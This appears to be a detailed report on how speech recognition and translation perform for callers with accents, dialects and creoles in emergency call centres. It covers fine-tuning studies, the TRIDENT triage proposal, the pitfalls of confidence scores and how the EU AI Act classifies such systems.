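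A two-way service also translates the call-taker's reply for the caller. CISA notes that such services can also handle text messages to 911, and that some support American Sign Language. On spoken calls, the software first has to identify the caller's language, and it could get this wrong if the caller speaks a dialect or creole. If it took Haitian Creole for French, for example, the recogniser would try to match the speech to French words, and the translator would work from the resulting transcript.

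New Orleans began with a more cautious arrangement, which Fasold describes in NTIA's August 2024 fact sheet *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. The software translated the caller's words for the call-taker but not the call-taker's replies. Staff used it at the start of a call, while they waited for a human interpreter. Even a rough translation is useful then, because the call-taker may learn that there is a fire, and where, before the interpreter answers. The interpreter can then correct any mistakes, a check that a centre loses if it drops the interpreter to save time.

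None of these centres or their suppliers appears to have published error rates by accent, dialect or language for voice agents or translation. There also seems to be no documented case of an American 911 centre's voice agent misrouting a caller because of an accent, or of its live translation leading to the wrong response. This is only mildly reassuring, because a caller who hangs up on a voice agent leaves little trace, and only a reviewer who understands the original recording can spot a mistranslation.

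### The claim that AI can decipher unclear speech

The same NTIA fact sheet says that AI transcription and translation can "help decipher difficult-to-understand speech patterns" and so help callers in distress. It supports its claims for AI with statements from three 911 directors, in Colorado, California and New Orleans. They discuss workload, cost, staff morale and answer times, and Fasold also discusses translation. None of them describes a case in which the software understood a caller whom a call-taker couldn't.

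The tests described in earlier sections mostly suggest the opposite, since recognisers did worse with shouted and frightened speech. The fact sheet also says that AI can accurately transcribe addresses, which those tests don't support either.

The claim could still be true for some calls. A recogniser trained on many accents might understand a speaker whose accent is new to the call-taker, and a transcript gives the call-taker a second chance to catch a word. A centre could test this by playing difficult calls to call-takers with and without a transcript and comparing how many addresses and symptoms they get right.

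### How callers change their speech for a machine

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed and interviewed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson about consumer voice technology such as Siri. When it failed to recognise their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using it. The Atlanta questionnaire was different from the one used in the other three places, where 72.9% spoke louder, 71.3% slowed down and 59.7% changed their words.

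Many also changed their accent or dialect. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." Someone in Tucson described "thinking a lot more about how I'm talking" than in everyday life. Liang and Wassink cite research suggesting that switching dialects takes mental effort, because the speaker has to suppress the one that doesn't suit the situation.

The study relies on what people remember doing and has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to machines. It therefore can't show how much more often dialect speakers have to adapt. It is better evidence of how they adapt, and most of their strategies would be harder to use in an emergency.

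A caller who is out of breath can't easily slow down, and one giving chest compressions has little attention left for pronunciation. The BERSt recordings of shouting actors suggest that speaking louder may make recognition worse. Repeating a word may work, since recognisers are inconsistent, but it takes time. About a fifth of the participants sometimes asked another person to use the device for them, but an emergency caller may be alone.

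Giving up is the most worrying response, because a caller who abandons a non-emergency line may never report a problem that was more serious than it sounded, whereas a Siri user can type instead. Callers may also not complain. Some participants blamed themselves even though they knew that the technology wasn't made for people like them, and the Gulf Coast group, which included people from Louisiana, expressed the most self-blame. A centre in that region couldn't conclude from a lack of complaints that its agent understood everyone.

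The New Orleans agent requires less of callers than most, because it transfers them to a human if they say anything except "yes". A frightened caller doesn't need particular words or a particular accent to get through. An agent that asks an open question such as "What are you calling about?" could protect callers in a similar way by transferring them the first time it fails to understand them, before they start to shout, slow down or switch dialect.

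## Retraining recognisers on Scottish and Jamaican speech

Developers usually adapt a recogniser to an accent by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This usually reduces errors on similar speech. It is harder to tell whether it narrows the accent gap, because many researchers test only the group whose speech they trained on, and other speakers' transcripts may have improved just as much.

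### How fine-tuning works

OpenAI trained the original Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio. That training set the models' parameters, the millions of numbers that determine which words come out for a given recording. Fine-tuning adjusts these numbers using far fewer recordings:

1. People transcribe recordings of the speech that the recogniser handles badly and set some aside for testing.
2. The recogniser processes one of the other recordings and gives a probability to each possible next word.
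3. A program calculates the loss, which is high when the correct word had a low probability.
4. The program changes the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the rest of the recordings, often several times over.
6. The researchers measure WER on the recordings they set aside.

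For a transcript of N words, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(correct word | audio, correct words before it)

Suppose a Scottish caller says "minute", and the recogniser gives "moment" a probability of 0.6 and "minute" only 0.2. The loss for that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability of "minute" to 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.4. But the same parameters are used to recognise every other word, so a change that corrects "minute" can improve or worsen recognition of words that never came up in training.

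### Calls to two Scottish services

Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on real calls to two public services. One is a charity in north-east Scotland that advises people on matters such as debt, benefits and the law. The other is a housing association in the south-east. Most callers had Scottish accents (78% at the charity and 93% at the housing association).

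The researchers trained one copy of Whisper on 47 hours of the charity's calls and another on 46 hours of the housing association's. They then tested both copies on about five more hours from each service, and on studio recordings of people with various British accents reading aloud.

| Recogniser | Studio recordings | Charity's calls | Housing association's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
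| Trained on the charity's calls | 4.0% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Trained on the housing association's calls | 4.0% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Accent is only one reason the original Whisper did so much worse on the calls than on the studio recordings. The callers were talking freely over phone or internet lines, often about specialised subjects, and OpenAI may have trained Whisper on the studio recordings.

Each copy made the fewest errors on its own service's calls, but both also improved on the other's. Training on the housing association's calls lowered the charity's WER by 2.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for training on the charity's own. Training on the charity's calls lowered the housing association's WER by 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 points for training on its own. In both cases, training on the other service's calls gave about 29% of the reduction that came from training on the service's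 own.

Torgbi and colleagues suggest that the two dialects share features. That is plausible, but the two sets of calls probably also had similar sound quality, and professional transcribers prepared both. A recogniser could have learned the transcribers' habits from either set.

Those transcription differences raised the fine-tuned copies' WER on the studio recordings. The copies wrote "southeastern" for "south eastern" and "10.30" for "half past 10", and kept a speaker's slip ("trough sorry trough") that the reference transcript left out, all of which WER counts as errors. After the researchers adjusted for spacing, dates and American spellings, the copies did about as well on these recordings as the original Whisper.

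On the calls, the same effect probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is, because the copies had learned the style of the reference transcripts. Torgbi and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors were differences such as "all right" and "alright", but they did not recalculate the calls' WER without them. Some of the improvement is certainly real. The original Whisper transcribed "female" as "email" and Cambuslang, a town near Glasgow, as "canvas lying", and fine-tuning corrected both.

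Fine-tuning also introduced new mistakes. The original Whisper transcribed "Yes it is snowing in Copenhagen" correctly, but one fine-tuned copy produced "now ending" and the other "9". "Mutually assured destruction" became "neutrally assured destruction". Torgbi and colleagues think the copies had come to depend too much on sound and too little on context.

Another error, "court name" for "Courtney", may have a simpler cause, since callers to a legal advice charity probably mention courts often. Similarly, a recogniser trained on emergency calls might produce common emergency phrases when nobody has said them.

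Torgbi and colleagues labelled the speakers' accents but published no separate error rates for Scottish and English callers, so their study doesn't show whether the accent gap narrowed.

### Songs in Jamaican Patois

Jamaican Patois is a mainly spoken creole related to English. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,110 transcribed clips of Jamaican songs, about 42.6 hours in total, to train recognisers on it (*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*). Without extra training, Whisper large had a word error rate (WER) of 89% on Patois, compared with about 5% on standard English. After training on 40 hours of clips, Whisper medium had a WER of 30%.

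These figures come from different models because the researchers lacked the computing power to fine-tune Whisper large. The improvement is still convincing, because even Whisper tiny, which is about a fiftieth the size of Whisper large, reached 70% after training.

How well the result applies to phone calls is much less certain. Singers stretch words, follow a rhythm and compete with instruments, while callers speak conversationally over a poor line. Some of the improvement may again come from the recogniser learning the transcribers' spelling, especially in a language people seldom write.

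Madden and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on standard English. If accuracy on it stayed the same, the gap between the two languages fell from about 84 points to 25, though this comparison is between songs and speech.

### How much data it takes to halve the errors

Madden and colleagues trained four sizes of Whisper on three amounts of data, which gave them twelve results:

| Training data | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
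|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 hours | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

They fitted a formula to these results:

WER = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

where M is the number of parameters, D is the hours of training data, and WER is a fraction (0.30 means 30%).

Doubling the data multiplies the word error rate by 2^−0.269, or 0.83, which removes about 17% of the errors. Halving the errors takes about 13 times as much data (2^(1/0.269)). Starting from 40 hours, that would be about 530 hours of transcribed Patois, and halving the errors again would take nearly 7,000. Doubling the model's size helps about as much as doubling the data, removing about 16% of the errors.

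These forecasts are shaky because the data covers only a single doubling, from 20 hours to 40. Over that doubling, errors fell by 11% for Whisper tiny but by 25% for Whisper medium, so the formula's 17% is an average that matches neither model. If Whisper medium's errors kept falling by 25% per doubling, halving them would take about five times the data, not thirteen.

Progress could also stall. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) found that Whisper generally improved fastest over the first 50 hours of training, and that later progress depended heavily on the language. Its WER for Luganda fell from 99% with one hour of data to 20% with 200 hours, but its WER for Ewe was still above 30% after 100 hours.

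### Collecting African American English

Companies can't rely on their own voice products for recordings of African American English. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that many Black users have learned to move away from the dialect when talking to these products, so the recordings contain little natural speech. Google, where Heldreth works, therefore agreed to fund a new collection of recordings with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington.

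Researchers at Howard University held events in several cities where local Black panellists discussed culture and AI. They then invited people to sign up for three weeks of recording. The university reports that the collection has about 600 hours of speech and represents 32 states.

It is too early to say how much the project has reduced errors. In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, one of whom co-leads the project, describe more than 200 hours of transcribed answers to questions. They report that fine-tuning on this speech is lowering WER, but give no figures. They also compare commercial recognisers' results with published benchmarks rather than with results from white speakers answering the same questions, so they can't yet measure a racial gap.

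In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on part of a 344-hour collection of interviews from the American South, which fieldworkers recorded between 1969 and 1983.

| Test recordings | Original Whisper | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| The same Southern interviews | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| African American English (part of CORAAL) | 23.0% | 19.1% |
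| Southerners reading aloud | 5.1% | 6.5% |

The result for the Southern interviews is probably too favourable. Coats divided the recordings by segment rather than by speaker, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. The CORAAL result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that training on one dialect can help with a related one.

When an interviewer asked for the name of a medicine, the original Whisper transcribed the answer, "Iodine", as "I don't", but the fine-tuned version got it right. This correction is especially relevant to call-taking because emergency callers also give many one-word answers.

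Coats did not compare Black and white speakers, so it is again unclear whether any gap narrowed. Better evidence comes from the 2023 experiment described earlier, in which training one recogniser on audio selected for African American English cut its relative disparity by more than a third.

### Who owns the speech

A community could record its speech for researchers and then have to pay for the product a company builds with it. Under an agreement with Google meant to prevent some of this, Howard owns the recordings and decides who may use them. The first release was only for historically Black colleges and universities, with wider access to be considered later, although Google can use the recordings in its own products. This gives the community's institutions some control, but it also prevents most companies that supply emergency centres from training on the collection for now.

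Such arrangements seem to be rare. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech and language technology. They found that none of the 31 technical papers let the community define fairness or lead an audit. They also describe continuing concerns about consent, ownership and the sale of people's speech as data, and propose involving communities at every stage, including after a system is in use.

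Training a recogniser on emergency calls adds to the consent problems described earlier. Deleting the recordings later doesn't remove their influence from the model, and a supplier might want to sell the improved model elsewhere. A centre would need to settle rights to the model in its contract before training began.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss, which can favour large groups. Suppose that 90 recordings have one accent and 10 have another. A change that lowers the loss by 0.1 for the large group and raises it by 0.5 for the small one still improves the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, would reject this change if the small group was already the worst served, because it minimises the highest group loss:

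loss to minimise = the largest of the groups' average losses

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) tested this on conversations in 26 English accents. It also tested a combination of ordinary training, group DRO and two other methods intended to stop the model relying on misleading patterns. In the table, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest WER across accents. Seamless is a family of Meta models.

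| Training | Whisper large: average WER | Whisper large: gap | Seamless medium: average WER | Seamless medium: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points | 67.2% | 42.5 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 40.5% | 50.8 points |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 points | 26.8% | 38.2 points |
| Combination | 24.1% | 30.8 points | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

For Whisper large, ordinary fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap. The combination lowered the average error rate further but left the gap about the same, while group DRO alone gave a higher average error rate and a wider gap than ordinary fine-tuning. For Seamless medium, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average error rate but widened the gap, and the combination narrowed it.

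The starting figures for Whisper are somewhat suspect. A gap of 114 points is possible only if the recogniser added many words that nobody said. In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) measured a WER of about 30% on the same collection for the much smaller Whisper small, roughly half what Swain and colleagues report for Whisper large. Much of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from stopping the recogniser from adding words. The collection also has only 40 hours of speech, so one unusual speaker could determine an accent's result.

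Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, explain one way in which group DRO can go wrong. It repeatedly increases the weight of groups with a high loss. In the type of recogniser they studied, longer recordings tend to have a higher loss even when the transcript is good, so a group can take nearly all the weight just because its recordings are long. They compared batches of equal duration and changed the rule for updating the weights:

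new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss / (old weight + α))

where η sets the size of the update and α is a constant. Dividing by the old weight slows the growth of groups that already have a lot of weight.

The tests covered languages, not dialects, and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO raised the error rate for the worst-served language in 7 of 14 tests. The corrected method lowered that error rate in all 14, by up to 47.1%, and usually lowered the average error rate too. The worst-served languages caught up somewhat, but large differences remained. Such methods also need a label for each speaker's group and can't help with a dialect that nobody has recorded.

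### When the improvement doesn't carry over

A fine-tuned recogniser may overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training recordings instead of the dialect. This may be why the version of Whisper fine-tuned on CORAAL did so badly on the Princeville film.

ElGhazaly and colleagues studied this problem using the gap in errors between men and women. They fine-tuned Whisper small on short recordings from 593 people. On new speakers from the same collection, the gender gap fell from 8.2 points to 3.2, and WER fell for both groups. But on clinical interviews, WER roughly doubled, from 20.1% to 43.6% for women and from 21.1% to 42.2% for men. The gap there was still below two points, so measuring only the gap would not have revealed the rise in errors.

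Training on equal numbers of recordings from men and women worked better on the clinical interviews, lowering WER to about 17% for both groups, but it narrowed the gap less on the original collection, to 4.4 points. The learning rate, rather than the balance, may explain the improvement, because the researchers used a rate a hundred times lower for this version. All three versions with the lower rate did well on the clinical interviews, while both versions with the higher rate did badly.

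### Training on artificial emotion

Collections of real speech under stress are small and hard to share, so Wu and Lee (2026), in *ASR for Affective Speech*, generated emotional speech instead. They used three voice generators to produce 6,000 audiobook sentences in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. They kept clips that sounded clearly emotional and were transcribed with more wrong words than the original reading, but no more missing or added words. They then used these clips to fine-tune Qwen2-Audio, a speech-capable language model from Alibaba.

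On three sets of real emotional speech, WER fell at best from 15.8% to 15.6%, from 15.4% to 14.4% and from 9.3% to 8.7%. Accuracy on ordinary audiobook speech hardly changed. The filtering was important because, on two of the three sets, training on unfiltered clips from any of the generators made recognition worse.

The reductions in WER were largest for the most emotional speech, so the gap between calm and emotional speech probably narrowed a little. But the largest reduction was only one point, whereas shouting added 14 points to Whisper turbo's WER in the BERSt recordings. Wu and Lee also did not generate fearful speech or compare accents.

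### No tests on emergency callers

None of these researchers tested a fine-tuned recogniser on emergency callers. The Scottish calls are the closest match because they are real conversations with people who need help, but most of those people were probably much calmer than someone reporting a fire. Fine-tuning also nearly halved the errors on the Chicago police recordings, but those speakers were officers and dispatchers. A recogniser trained on calm dialect speech might still fail when the same speakers shout.

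An emergency centre could train a recogniser on its own calls, and the Scottish project is a practical model. The company kept its private recordings on its own servers, while university researchers worked with public data and passed on their methods. This would work best for a dialect that many callers speak. If a typical call lasted three minutes, 46 hours of audio would be 920 calls. For a community that made one call in 200, somebody would have to check the dialect of about 184,000 calls to find that many, then transcribe the 920.

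The Scottish project had to destroy its recordings within three months, so it can't use them to fine-tune a newer recogniser or let other researchers check the results. A centre under similar rules would have to collect and transcribe new calls each time it replaced its recogniser.

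## A Caribbean proposal to send uncertain calls to a person first

Even a recogniser trained on local speech will misunderstand some callers, so an emergency centre needs a plan for those calls. In December 2025 Galbraith and colleagues proposed one for the Caribbean, called TRIDENT. It uses the recogniser's uncertainty and signs of distress in the caller's voice to decide which callers a person should hear first. They had not tested it on Caribbean emergency calls, and they call this the most critical gap in their work.

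TRIDENT is mainly for hurricanes and other disasters, when more people call than the centre can answer. A waiting caller hears a recorded prompt to say what is wrong, then speaks for 15 to 30 seconds. Software on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, takes 45 to 60 seconds to process the statement, then moves the call up or down the queue. The software needs no internet connection, but callers still need a working phone line. A person eventually answers every call and decides what help to send.

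### Three signals and eight queue rules

TRIDENT's recogniser is Whisper medium, fine-tuned on about 28,000 clips from BBC Caribbean broadcasts. It gives each statement a confidence score, and TRIDENT counts a score of 0.7 or more as high. Broadcasters probably speak more calmly and use more standard English than many callers do.

Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, then reads the transcript and classifies the emergency. A fixed formula turns its answers into an urgency score of up to 100:

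urgency = hazard (5 to 30) + threat to life (0, 15 or 30) + vulnerable people (0 or 15) + scale (up to 30)

A score of 50 or more is high. In Galbraith and colleagues' examples, a report of a pothole scores 10 and "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) scores 80.

The last signal comes straight from the audio, so it works even if the transcript is nonsense:

distress = 0.30 × pitch + 0.35 × pitch variation + 0.20 × loudness + 0.15 × jitter

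Each component ranges from 0 to 1, and a total above 0.5 is high. Jitter is tiny irregularities from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

The pitch component can miss fear that has raised a man's pitch before the call begins. Because men's voices are usually lower than women's, the software estimates the caller's sex from the average pitch of the first three seconds. It compares the caller's pitch with 120 Hz if that average is below 165 Hz, and with 200 Hz otherwise. If fear had already raised a man's pitch from 123.9 to 200.1 Hz, as in the helicopter recording that Galbraith and colleagues rely on, the software would treat his pitch as a woman's ordinary pitch and score the component at about 0 instead of 1.

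The three signals together determine a call's place in the queue:

| Confidence | Urgency | Distress | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Immediate |
| Low | High | High | Immediate |
| High | High | Low | Elevated (answer within 1–2 minutes) |
| Low | High | Low | Elevated (answer within 1–2 minutes) |
| High | Low | High | Monitor (anxiety or emergency?) |
| Low | Low | High | Immediate |
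| High | Low | Low | Routine |
| Low | Low | Low | Standard queue, with a check of audio quality |

Callers who sound extremely distressed can skip most of the processing and reach the front in about 12 seconds.

Galbraith and colleagues write that low confidence should raise a call's priority. In this table it does so only when the caller sounds distressed and the transcript doesn't seem urgent. A calm Patois speaker whose garbled transcript scores 0.6 and contains nothing urgent stays in the standard queue, with a note about a possible technical problem. A separate rule flags any call that scores below 0.4 for immediate human review, but the table makes no exception for these calls.

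### Does stress bring out the home dialect?

The case for treating low confidence as a sign of need runs as follows:

1. Stress weakens a speaker's ability to suppress the dialect they grew up with.
2. For many Caribbean callers that dialect is a creole, so they use more of it in an emergency.
3. Recognisers do worse on creole, so their confidence falls.
4. Low confidence combined with a distressed voice therefore marks a caller in need.

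The idea of suppression comes from David Green's 1998 theory of bilingual speech, in which both of a bilingual's languages stay active and the speaker has to hold back the unwanted one. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* cites earlier work for the claim that stress and fatigue weaken this control. Galbraith and colleagues cite an experiment by Gollan and Ferreira for the effect of stress, but that experiment wasn't about stress. As *What about proactive language control?* describes it, Spanish–English bilinguals named pictures in whichever language they liked.

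More recent experiments give the theory only partial support. In *No evidence that selection is resource-demanding in conflict and bilingual language production*, Spinelli and Sulpizio (2025) had 48 Italians name pictures in English while doing an easy or hard memory task. Knowing Italian makes "elephant" (*elefante*) easier to produce but "horse" (*cavallo*) harder. If a heavy mental load weakened the suppression of Italian, the difference between such words should have grown under the hard task, but it did not.

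In *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich (2026) asked 78 Chinese–English bilinguals to name pictures while listening for a particular tone. When they had to use one language throughout, the extra task slowed their English by 72 milliseconds and their Chinese by only 24. This fits TRIDENT's theory, since the task affected Chinese, their first language, less. When a cue told them which language to use for each picture, the extra task slowed Chinese more than English, apparently because they suppressed Chinese more strongly. When they could choose freely, the extra task made them switch languages slightly less often, and they seem to have used Chinese when they couldn't quickly find the English word.

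An emergency caller is more like the participants who could choose their language, so some drift towards the home dialect is plausible. But listening for a tone is very different from watching your house flood, and these experiments used two separate languages. *No evidence for a mixing benefit*, a study of people who speak both a dialect and a standard variety, suggests that they may keep both active. Bilinguals are often faster when they can mix languages than when they must keep to one, which suggests that holding one back takes effort. The study found no such benefit for dialect speakers, so speaking the standard may take them less effort than the theory assumes.

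The Caribbean evidence is even thinner. Galbraith and colleagues cite Patrick's *Urban Jamaican Creole* (1999) for the claim that stress makes Jamaicans shift between creole and standard English. The book's summary relates speech in Kingston to class, education, age and other social factors, and none of its chapters is about emotional stress. Creole is also not every Jamaican's strongest variety. Wassink's *Theme and variation in Jamaican vowels* compared ten speakers who mainly used creole with nine who mainly used Jamaican English. Someone who grew up speaking English at home has no creole to fall back on in the way the theory requires.

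Recognisers make more errors on Patois, as the music transcription tests showed. But a low confidence score may have causes other than a change in the caller's speech. A person who always speaks Patois may get a low score when reporting a pothole, and so may anyone on a bad line. In a hurricane, callers may shout to be heard over the wind, which would also raise the distress score. Distress doesn't always lower confidence either, since Li and colleagues found higher confidence scores for angry speech than for neutral speech.

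A caller's voice may still carry some useful information. *Can Voices Predict Emergency Severity?*, an exploratory study of ambulance calls, reports that raised pitch and faster speech were more common in critical cases, but gives no figures.

If a caller sounds desperate and the software can't make out the words, a person should listen, whether the cause is dialect, noise or a poor microphone. This is the most useful queue rule, and it doesn't depend on the theory. The theory matters more if a centre takes the low score as evidence that the emergency is serious, because moving one caller forward makes somebody else wait.

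### What an average confidence score hides

TRIDENT calculates confidence from tokens, the words or pieces of words that the recogniser produces one at a time:

confidence = exp( (1/N) × Σ log P(token i | audio, tokens before it) )

N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the recogniser gave to each one. The result is a kind of average, which means many easy words can outweigh one doubtful word.

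Take a statement of 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.98 and one with 0.30:

confidence = exp( (19 × ln 0.98 + ln 0.30) / 20 ) = exp(−0.079) ≈ 0.92

This is far above the 0.7 threshold, even though the doubtful token may be a misrecognized "not". The score would fall below 0.7 only if that token's probability dropped to about 0.001. TRIDENT's callers speak for up to 30 seconds, which usually means more than 20 tokens, so a single word would have even less effect.

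If "my husband is not breathing" becomes "my husband is now breathing", the language model will probably find no threat to life. The call then no longer counts as urgent, because even the highest hazard score plus 5 points for one affected person comes to only 35. It would go into the routine queue if the wife is calm, or be put on "monitor" if she is distressed, where the call-taker has to consider whether she is just anxious. The same distressed call would have gone straight to the front if the recogniser had been less confident.

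Galbraith and colleagues chose a single score because they think triage needs an overall judgement of the transcript. A single score is reasonable for deciding whether a transcript is readable. For anything more, the centre should also check the lowest word scores, especially for negatives, numbers and street names. This would catch the word scored 0.30 in the example, but not an error the recogniser scored at 0.95.

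### Is 0.7 the same for every accent?

A threshold treats callers equally only if a given score indicates the same accuracy for each of them. If transcripts scoring 0.8 are usually right for standard speakers but often wrong for Patois speakers, the software will let through more bad transcripts of Patois speech. No published study seems to have tested this for the accents and recognisers that emergency centres would use.

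*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that on out-of-domain speech, a recogniser's raw word confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, depending on the confidence level. A separate confidence model, trained on 20,000 matching utterances, cut the largest gap to 12 points without changing the recogniser. A Caribbean centre could train a similar model, but would need transcribed local calls.

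*Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) found similar recogniser confidence for most speech sounds from native and non-native children. If the recogniser makes more mistakes with one group, similar confidence means that it is more overconfident about that group.

Adjusting the scores doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. When Li and colleagues calibrated one recogniser's scores, the difference between the scores for right and wrong words became smaller. A centre needs scores that match the recogniser's accuracy on average and are also lower for wrong transcripts.

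### Recognisers that leave a gap

Machine learning software can be designed to withhold an answer, an idea that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to 1957. The paper explains that the system can instead pass a doubtful case to a human expert or a stronger model, or collect more data.

Most such systems reject a whole utterance. *RAS* (2026) proposes that a recogniser instead mark only the uncertain part, for example "my husband is [unclear] breathing". This would suit emergency calls well because the call-taker would know what to ask about, whereas a fluent but wrong sentence may make a reader less watchful.

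A centre also has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. TRIDENT's 0.7 threshold has no firm basis. Galbraith and colleagues say it comes partly from an initial calibration and partly from the literature, and that they haven't optimised it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a better way to set a threshold, though for written questions. The developer takes examples with known answers, estimates the error rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target error rate.

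The guarantee covers new cases that resemble the examples, so a centre would have to check each dialect group separately. To be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of one group's accepted transcripts contain a serious error, it would need about 300 accepted transcripts from that group with no serious errors.

Holding every group to the same error rate can also mean sending most of one group's cases to a person. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), language models answered written questions in English and African languages. To match the English error rate, a system could have accepted at most about half of the African-language answers, even with perfect confidence scores. With the actual scores, it could accept only 7.6%. The other 92% of the questions would have to go to a person or be left unanswered.

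### A thousand calls

Suppose that 1,000 people call during a storm, 200 of them in a dialect that the recogniser handles badly. A "serious error" here is one that changes the address or the urgency. All the rates are invented:

| | Standard speakers | Dialect speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged for low confidence | 80 (10%) | 100 (50%) | 180 |
| Transcripts with a serious error | 32 (4%) | 40 (20%) | 72 |
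| Serious errors flagged | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Serious errors not flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |

If a call-taker spends 30 seconds listening to each flagged statement, the flags add 90 minutes of work. Split among six call-takers, that is 15 minutes each, so if all 1,000 callers were already waiting, the last would wait about 15 minutes longer. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for evaluating human review as part of the system, including the resources it uses. In this example, most of the added time goes to false alarms, because 128 of the 180 flagged transcripts have no serious error.

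The flags don't bring all dialect speakers to the front either. If 30 of the 100 flagged dialect callers sound distressed, they go to the top. If the transcripts of another 20 contain urgent fragments, those callers go to the elevated queue. The remaining 50 stay in the standard queue if none of them scores below 0.4.

The unflagged calls may be more dangerous. Serious errors appear in 8 of the 720 unflagged transcripts from standard speakers (1.1%) and 12 of the 100 from dialect speakers (12%). Call-takers who learn from most of their calls to trust unflagged transcripts would be badly misled by those 12. A lower flag rate for a dialect could therefore mean that recognition has improved, or only that the software is giving its mistakes higher confidence scores.

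### Calm callers and addresses

TRIDENT's urgency score is meant for callers like the off-duty nurse who calmly reports that a child has stopped breathing. It should work well if the transcript is good, but if the nurse speaks Patois and the transcript is poor, the score may be too low, and the nurse's voice will carry no distress to make up for it.

The simplest fix is to extend immediate human review from scores below 0.4 to all scores below 0.7. In the example, one person could spend 25 minutes listening to the recordings of all 50 callers left in the standard queue, without waiting for their turn. Some would turn out to be accidental calls or reports of potholes. The New Orleans voice agent similarly sends callers back to a person whenever it doesn't get a clear "yes".

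Errors made with high confidence need a check that doesn't depend on the confidence score, and the obvious check for an address is to read it back to the caller. Automated phone systems have long done a version of this. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) explains that they use recognition confidence to decide whether to accept a request, ask for confirmation or reject it. Those systems could usually correct a mistake at the next turn of the conversation. An ambulance sent to the wrong street loses minutes, so an emergency centre should confirm every address before it sends help, however high the score.

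The call-taker should read the address back to the caller from the screen. Repeating it from memory checks only what the call-taker heard, and the ambulance may get its directions from the transcript. "Fifteen Nelson Street" and "fifty Nelson Street" sound alike over a bad line, so it is safer to say "one five". It is also safer to ask for a landmark, because a frightened caller may say "yes" to almost anything but has to name the landmark themselves.

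At ten seconds per call, reading back 1,000 addresses would take about 2 hours 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as listening to the 180 flagged statements. Reading them back would give the dialect speakers who had wrong transcripts with high confidence scores a chance to correct the address. Call-takers can check the most important symptom the same way. If the screen shows that the husband is breathing, the call-taker can ask, "Is he breathing now?"

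## European and American rules for AI in emergency calls

Emergency centres have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to test their software on different accents. This will change in the European Union in December 2027, at least for software that judges how urgent a call is. The most important American laws predate the software, and since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing some of the rules that could have helped callers with unfamiliar accents.

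### Which emergency software the EU counts as high-risk

Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" and those that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list as high-risk an assistant that transcribes a call live, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles Corti's software in Copenhagen, though the draft names no company. The draft also lists software that looks for life-threatening emergencies among waiting calls, as TRIDENT would. Both are high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because human involvement "has no effect on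 the classification". In Europe, Seattle's fire department therefore could not keep its prompts out of this category by arguing, as it has, that people make the decisions.

A tool that only transcribes falls outside the emergency-call category. The Commission's example is software for poor-quality calls, or for callers who are panicked or unable to communicate. Recognisers handle these calls worst. The Commission reasons that such a tool picks out keywords but doesn't evaluate the call. The distinction is narrow, because the high-risk assistant also detects keywords, and a transcript that drops "not" can mislead a call-taker even if the tool classifies nothing.

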